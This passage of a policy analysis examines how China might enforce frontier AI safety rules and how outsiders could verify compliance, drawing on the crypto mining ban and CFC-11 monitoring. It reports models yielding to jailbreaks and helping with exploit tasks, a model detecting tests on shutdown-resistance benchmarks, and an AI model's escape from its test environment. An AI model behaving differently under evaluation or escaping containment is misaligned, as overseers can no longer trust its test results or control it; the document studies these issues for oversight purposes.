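Both the drop to zero and the rebound are doubtful. Cambridge relied on a few mining pools (groups of miners who share their winnings) that covered only part of the network. It located miners by their internet addresses, which they can disguise by connecting through another country. Cambridge itself thought that some Chinese miners had probably kept working through the summer behind foreign addresses, and later felt safe enough to stop disguising their location. Installing so many machines in a single month would have been hard.

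The worldwide hashrate is better evidence, because anyone can estimate it from how quickly the network produces new blocks, wherever the miners are. It fell by 38 percent in June 2021, close to China's whole share, so most Chinese miners must really have switched off their machines that month. Some then moved abroad, while others secretly resumed mining in China or had hardly stopped. In November 2025, Reuters reported an industry estimate that China still had about 14 percent of the world's hashrate, helped by cheap electricity and surplus data centres in places such as Xinjiang.

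The ban thus probably cut mining substantially and lastingly, but never ended it. It worked better than the one-month pollution inspections, after which most of the improvement near power plants soon vanished. One reason is that officials kept the ban in place after the first drive.

Local interests weakened the ban on cryptocurrency mining, as they might weaken a limit on AI training. Xiao Yi, a former Party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, had supported a company with more than 160,000 mining machines, which at one point used about a tenth of the city's electricity. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and for abusing his power to help the company. Few AI officials have reason to fear a similar punishment for helping a local developer, because that is part of their job.

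Few national officials defended cryptocurrency mining, which used scarce electricity, helped people move money out of the country and did nothing for China's technological standing. AI, by contrast, has a State Council plan, ministries that promote it and a president who praises it. A ban on frontier training like the one on mining would conflict with the leadership's own industrial policy.

Mining machines work independently, so an owner can scatter them among warehouses and small hydropower stations. Training a frontier model usually takes thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, which makes the chips much harder to scatter. But their illegal use is easier to disguise. After the ban, a building full of mining machines was evidence of a violation, whereas a building full of AI chips is legal and may even receive a subsidy. An inspector could not tell an illegal training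 run from a legal one by looking at the electricity bill.

### Three demands compared

How long a safety demand could last depends partly on how much it slows Chinese developers compared with their rivals. China's leading developers seem to release an important model every two to five months. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was out by early July 2026 and GLM-5.3 followed in August, while Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and had a successor, K3.1 Pro, by early December.

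Chinese models are also only slightly behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

#### A two-week hold

Suppose first that a campaign made every frontier developer wait two weeks between launching a model and publishing its weights. Z.ai has already waited that long once. Moonshot took 11 days to publish the weights of Kimi K3, so the rule would have delayed their release by three more days.

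The delay would not grow over time, because a developer could keep selling its service and training its next model while it waited. If it launched a new model every two months, its newest weights would be unavailable about a quarter of the time, but users could still download the previous model.

Officials could probably keep up this demand for years, because it is easy to obey and to check. But if testers found a serious problem during the two weeks, officials would need another power to stop the release.

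#### A ban on weights above a threshold

Officials might instead ban developers from publishing the weights of any model among the world's ten most capable, a threshold they could borrow from the export draft. A developer could publish a model once better ones had pushed it out of the top ten. With so many new models coming out, that might take three to six months, though this is a rough guess.

China's best open models are now three months behind the best closed ones, and the ban would widen that gap to six to nine months. At six months behind, they would be level with the best American open model. If they fell further behind, users who wanted the best free model would increasingly choose an American one, and China would begin to lose the influence that Schaefer expects Beijing to protect. Opposition to the ban would therefore become serious after about three months. The ban could last longer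 if American developers also held back their weights, or if an attack using a Chinese model had frightened the leadership.

A fixed limit on size might survive longer because developers could work around it. If officials banned the release of weights for models above 2 trillion parameters, a company could build one with 1.9 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked in the top ten with only 1.6 trillion. Such a ban would restrict the industry less, but it would allow the release of some of the most capable models.

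#### A cap on training

A cap on the computing power used to train a model would slow development itself, so the delay would grow every year. The size of the delay depends on how fast algorithms improve, since better algorithms get more out of the same computing power.

The following numbers are assumptions. Suppose better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as useful every year, and a developer short of chips would also have doubled its computing. Without a cap, its effective computing grows sixfold in a year (3 × 2). With a cap, it grows threefold. If a model's ability improves by the same amount each time effective computing doubles, the capped developer's speed is:

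*log 3 ÷ log 6 ≈ 0.61 of normal*

In 12 months the developer makes about 7.4 months of normal progress, so it loses 4.6 months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, its share of normal progress is log 6 ÷ log 12, or about 0.72, and it loses 3.4 months. A three-month gap would therefore grow to six to eight months after one year and ten to twelve after two, if the Americans kept their present pace. The true loss could be larger, because researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

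This assumes the cap is low enough to matter from the start, and the export draft's figure of 10²⁶ operations might not be. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each piece of text, times the number of pieces in its training data. For DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Developers have since trained larger models, but Nanfengchuang's examples all cross the thresholds by size or ranking. A cap at 10²⁶ might be easy to announce because it would stop hardly any developers at first.

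A lower cap would give developers a strong reason to cheat. They could split a training run into stages and report each one as a separate project, or rent computers abroad. Officials would have to inspect the records of data centres, some of which belong to local governments that want them kept busy. Companies that obeyed the cap would fall behind those that didn't, and would probably complain to the ministry about it.

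| Demand | Likely delay | How officials could check | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week hold on weights | Up to two weeks per model | Compare launch and upload dates | Years |
| Ban on weights of top-ten models | Three to six months per model | Search the sites that host models | About three months before serious opposition |
| Cap on training that slows developers | Three to five months for each year of the cap | Audit data centres and training records | Weeks or months, unless the United States accepts one too |

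The last column gives rough estimates for ordinary times, and American policy could change them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes Washington as choosing between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of its limits on chips and computing. Stricter limits would make Chinese developers more dependent on other people's chips to run their models, so a ban on open weights would hurt them more. A deal could make it easier for both governments to accept the same restraint.

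### From a campaign to a standing rule

The cryptocurrency mining ban lasted partly because the NDRC put mining on its list of industries to be eliminated. Officials could then refuse new projects, and banks and power companies had a standing reason to turn miners away. To last, a frontier AI safeguard would also need to be part of a procedure that continues after the inspectors leave.

The export controls already include a path from a temporary measure to a permanent one. The two ministries' announcement of 16 October requires exporters to register the listed technologies before transferring them abroad until the revised list takes effect, when the permanent controls begin to apply. The ministries could require a developer to include its dangerous-capability test results when it applies for an open-release licence, or delay the automatic licence by two weeks. Either change would be much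 easier than passing an AI law. The commerce ministry would need CAICT or another tester to judge the results, and would have to stop letting companies export as soon as they report a release.

Somebody would also have to pay for the testing every year. Yuyuan Tantian points out that testing a model for risks takes far less computing power than training one, so research institutes and government departments can do it too. Specialists who can judge the results would still be scarce.

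The rule would be most likely to last if industrial officials had their own reasons to keep it. For example, the NDRC could require hospitals, power companies and other state buyers in AI Plus projects to choose models that had passed the tests. Developers that had paid for testing would have an advantage over those that hadn't, and would object if officials dropped the requirement. The buyers would also benefit, since an agent could damage their systems. The requirement would work for ordinary models and cyber risks, but it would give developers little reason to limit systems they never sell.

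The Interim Measures went from public draft to binding rule in four months, the same length as the 2026 Qinglang campaign on AI. If officials published a draft rule in the first week of a similar campaign, it could take effect as the campaign ended, before developers had time to resume their old practices.

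## What outsiders could learn about compliance

Once a rule on frontier testing took effect, foreign governments would want to know whether Chinese developers were obeying it, especially if the United States had accepted some restraint in return. Hospitals and banks that run Chinese models would want to know too. None of them can inspect the developers' laboratories, so they would have to rely on what companies and officials publish and on the models themselves.

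How much outsiders could learn depends on what the rule covers. Skilled people abroad can check safeguards that concern the model or its release, such as a duty to make the model refuse cyberattack requests or a two-week wait before publishing weights. Outsiders mostly have indirect clues about what a company does in private, such as whether it ran a biological evaluation or restricted an internal model.

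### What each kind of evidence can show

The table ranks seven kinds of evidence by how much they would usually reveal, starting with the most useful.

| Evidence | What it can show | What someone could fake | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of published weights | What the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail | Scores on public tests, by training on the questions | The developer's own tests and all unpublished models |
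| Tests through a public service | How the model behaves behind the company's filters | The version that testers receive | Abilities that the filters block, and internal models |
| Release timing | Whether a company waited | The reason for waiting | What the company did while it waited |
| Leaks | Internal results or private orders from officials | The whole document | Whatever nobody leaks |
| Company documents | What a company promises or admits | Test results and the dates of records | Tests with embarrassing results |
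| Signs of computing use | Roughly how much computing a company or country has | The owner or purpose of a data centre | What the chips are working on |
| Official tallies | How busy the inspectors were | The counts | Violations that inspectors missed |

Official tallies rank last as evidence of compliance because outsiders can't check them. The totals from the Qinglang campaigns, for example, would look much the same whether inspectors had caught most violators or very few.

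CAICT's results have a similar weakness because most are anonymous. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT's coding study covered nine models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the 15 high risk, but a foreign reader can't tell which company to ask about them.

Release dates are harder to fake because the websites that host models record when a developer uploads the weights. Anyone could confirm that Z.ai waited to publish GLM-5.3, though not that it spent the time on testing. Webster also concludes from the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not regard any of them as an unacceptable risk. The inference seems reasonable, but it assumes officials knew what the models could do.

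Leaks are one of the few ways outsiders can learn about internal models or a private phone call from a regulator, but they are rare and a competitor could forge one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a comparison of developers by an American nonprofit, found major gaps in whistleblowing policies at a group of companies that included Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. A Chinese employee who told foreigners about a skipped test could also face prosecution if officials treated the information as a secret.

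### How rarely developers publish results

No Chinese rule in 2026 required developers to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests, and few did. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match published safety results to a specific model in only 31 cases. Nine models, or 1.1 percent, had published results at launch.

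According to the Russian news site SecurityLab, the study also found that results for another 16 models came after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. If a model's weights are open, people have been downloading it throughout a six-week delay. Only three of the nine launch documents covered cyberattack or biological capabilities, or about one in every 286 releases.

The count gives a weak language model from 2021 the same weight as Kimi K3. Many of the 857 models probably couldn't have helped anyone cause a catastrophe, so a separate figure for frontier models would be more useful. But published results don't seem much more common for newer models, since 93 percent of releases of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had none.

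Concordia AI found a much higher rate, with three of 13 developers, or 23 percent, having published risk results. The difference arises largely because Concordia AI counted developers, while SemiAnalysis counted models. A company that published results for one model but not for its next 50 would count as a success in Concordia AI's survey but would barely affect SemiAnalysis's percentage.

Neither figure measures how many tests companies ran. A developer may withhold a bad result to avoid trouble with regulators, and it has good reason to withhold details that would help someone make a pathogen. A rule could allow for this by requiring developers to publish a summary and send the regulator a full report.

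American safety frameworks have weaknesses too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. DeepSeek's levels would be especially laborious to check because they depend on comparisons with rival models, which an outsider would also have to test.

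### What outside testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the test.

One part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that each start from a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall but never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

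The other part was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model initial access to the network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

A real company would usually be harder to attack. The simulated network had no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a path through the network. The test also included only ten attempts, and one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

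If China had required models to refuse such work, the failure of Kimi K3's safeguards to stop it would have been strong evidence of a violation, which outsiders could have obtained without visiting Moonshot. But the test doesn't show whether Moonshot had run a similar test and knew the result.

The testers ran only a few evaluations of Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. UK AISI planned to run the same wider set of cyber tests on it as on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro once the weights were public.

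#### GLM-5.2 on American servers

When a model's weights are open, outsiders can test it without giving the developer a chance to supply a more cautious version. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

CAISI then sent 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks to GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks without openly malicious wording, it never refused. GLM-5.2 might therefore pass a Chinese-style refusal test with obviously harmful questions and still help a hacker who phrased the job as ordinary technical work.

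It also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the result is better evidence of weak safeguards than of dangerous knowledge. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing, but CAISI did not do so, and the true risk of misuse could therefore be higher. Z.ai had reported no results on cyber capabilities or safeguards.

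Small differences in scores probably mean little. CAISI's report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month scored GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. If a regulator had set the limit at 23 percent, GLM-5.2 would have passed in the first report and failed in the second.

#### DeepSeek's commissioned test

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test one of its models. The resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), came out on 26 November, more than three months after 13 August, the date that appears to be in the model's name. The fee was agreed in advance and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, but a developer that chooses its own tester can choose a different one next time.

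The assessment compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. In all five areas, its dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open-weight and the best closed model. That seems to put it at L1 in every risk area of the policy DeepSeek published a week later.

Its safeguards were a bigger problem. When attackers kept adapting their jailbreaks, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, which a downloaded copy lacks, improved the model's resistance by 18 to 47 points.

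The model also often detected that it was being tested, particularly on benchmarks for misaligned behaviour and resistance to shutdown. Concordia AI therefore advises caution about those results. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results could mislead its developer as easily as a foreign tester, even if nobody intended to cheat.

#### Following models over time

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models from several countries on the same benchmarks and combines the results into a Risk Index for each area of risk. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, as of the third quarter of 2025, the highest index reached so far had risen over the past year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. The GPT and Claude families had consistently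 low indices.

The 2026 editions were less reassuring. AI Safety in China reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had just launched a new version of the platform, so a change in method might explain part of the increase.

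A series like this could help researchers judge a campaign. They could compare Chinese models from before, during and after it with foreign models from the same months, much as Karplus and Wu compared power plants. If Chinese models became harder to misuse during the campaign and easier again six months later, that would suggest a relapse. However, each developer releases only a few important models a year, so one unusual model could distort the comparison.

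### The gas that gave factories away

Foreign scientists have checked one Chinese enforcement campaign from outside the country, with much better evidence than anyone has for AI. The campaign was against CFC-11, a gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to stop producing it by 2010. China reported that it had done so.

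CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years, so the atmosphere loses roughly a fiftieth of it each year. Scientists can therefore estimate how much people are still releasing:

*emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total*

In round numbers, if the air holds 5 million tonnes of the gas, about 100,000 tonnes should disappear in a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, people must have released about 60,000 tonnes, much of it perhaps from old foam.

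In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, although countries were reporting almost no production. The measurements pointed to eastern Asia but not to a particular country.

A year later, also in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source. Air monitors on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain places, and the researchers used weather models to trace where that air had been. They found that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase coming mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least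 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The monitors didn't cover western China or many other countries well enough to locate the rest.

The scientists could trace the gas to a region but not to particular factories. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11. China's environment ministry began a national inspection of foam makers that summer. It reported visiting more than 1,100 companies and finding the gas at only about ten. Anyone who relied on those figures might have thought the problem was tiny.

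Atmospheric measurements showed that CFC-11 emissions were large, and later that they had fallen. In 2021 *Nature* published two follow-up studies. Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their 2008–2012 level. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes less than its yearly emissions in 2014–2017.

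The 2018 campaign may not have caused the whole fall. Park and colleagues found that emissions of two related chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, dropped one to two years before those of CFC-11. Production had probably declined during 2017 and 2018, so part of the fall may have come before the campaign. Central pollution inspections in those years might have shut some of the workshops. Whatever the cause, foreigners could establish, without trusting the factories or the ministry, that the violations had mostly stopped.

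### Why AI leaves no such record

Monitors in Korea and Japan could measure the combined CFC-11 leaks from Chinese factories without China's permission, but a developer that skips a biological evaluation releases nothing that anyone could measure.

Published model weights are the closest equivalent to the gas that foam factories released into the atmosphere. Every copy is the same and lasts indefinitely, so foreigners can test them for years. But a developer chooses which weights to publish, whereas a factory could not keep its gas out of the atmosphere. If MiniMax had kept quiet about M4's escape from its test environment, no foreign test of its public models would have revealed it.

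Scientists studying CFC-11 could also compare a measured total with what countries reported. Nobody knows how many dangerous-capability tests Chinese developers should have run by now, or how many internal models they have, so outsiders can't spot a discrepancy in the same way. But outsiders who find a problem in a published model know immediately who made it, while the scientists didn't immediately know who had made the CFC-11.

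Outsiders could probably learn less about compliance from computing use than from atmospheric measurements, even though large data centres need chips, electricity and cooling that are hard to hide. The Bitcoin network's worldwide hashrate helped outsiders judge China's mining ban because miners have to send their results to a public network. A company can train a model without sending results to such a network.

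Even the number of chips in China is uncertain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. A large training run could easily go unnoticed among them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft export controls, would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months. Those chips would use about 48 megawatts, or roughly 3 percent of the total. Satellite images might reveal the building, but they wouldn't show what the chips inside were doing.

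### How much a clean test should count

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer ran a required biological evaluation. A foreign institute then tests the developer's newest model and finds nothing dangerous. The outsider should become more confident that the developer ran the evaluation, but by how much?

Bayes' rule gives the answer if the outsider can estimate how likely a clean result would be in each case. The numbers here are invented. If the developer ran the evaluation, it would probably have fixed or held back a dangerous model, so the chance of a clean result might be 90 percent. If it skipped the evaluation, the chance might still be 75 percent, because many models wouldn't be dangerous in this area anyway. The new probability that it ran the evaluation is:

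*(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.55*

The clean test raises the outsider's confidence only from 50 to 55 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other evidence, starting from 50 percent each time.

| New evidence | Chance of seeing it if the developer ran the evaluation | Chance if it skipped the evaluation | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean outside test | 90% | 75% | 55% |
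| Dangerous result in an outside test | 10% | 25% | 29% |
| Clean test of a much more capable model | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Complete test records, checked by a specialist | 95% | 10% | 90% |

A dangerous test result changes the estimate of compliance more than a clean one does. Clean results become more informative as models improve, because a very capable model is less likely to be harmless by luck. But if the model recognises tests and behaves well during them, a clean result is likely whether or not the developer complied, so it is weaker evidence.

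Clean tests from four institutes would raise an outsider's confidence to only about 67 percent, even if the results were independent. In practice, the institutes would be testing the same model, often with the same public benchmarks, so the later tests might add almost nothing.

A hospital deciding whether to use a model may care more about whether it is dangerous than whether its developer followed the rule. A clean test is much better evidence of safety than of compliance. But a government that wants to know whether a campaign changed how companies work would need to see the companies' records.

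### Inspections, incident reports and shared tests

Foreign inspectors are unlikely to get into Chinese laboratories soon, since both governments treat their best models as strategic assets. Chinese inspectors could still publish enough detail for outsiders to believe their findings. A report that listed every developer, the models inspected and the tests those models failed would be far more convincing than an announcement that everyone had complied.

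Developers could also make their records harder to invent afterwards. Before releasing a model, a company could publish a hash of its test records and weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Outsiders would learn nothing about the contents, but an inspector could later confirm that the company had not rewritten the records. This would prevent backdating, but the company could still choose an easy test.

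Incident reports could reveal problems with internal models, since outside tests miss these problems. Zhang and colleagues write that the European Union's code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which might make companies less afraid to report.

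If China adopted similar deadlines, it could pass the most serious reports to Washington through the new US–China incident channel. A year without reports could mean that nothing had gone wrong or that companies had kept quiet. Foreign researchers could look into this by checking whether incidents they already knew about had been reported. For example, if a Chinese AI agent had broken into a server in Singapore and no report of it ever arrived, they would know the system was not working.

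Shared tests may be the most practical step. CAISI and a Chinese tester such as CAICT could begin by running the same evaluation on the same open-weight model and comparing scores. The comparison would soon show whether differences in setup were changing the results, as may have happened with GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. They would need to keep some questions private so that developers couldn't train on them.

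Once American and Chinese testers' scores agreed on open models, each side could test its own country's unpublished models and share the results without handing over any weights. Each side would still have to trust the other's results for models it had never seen. But a false report could be discovered, because if the developer later published the weights, the other side could run the test itself.
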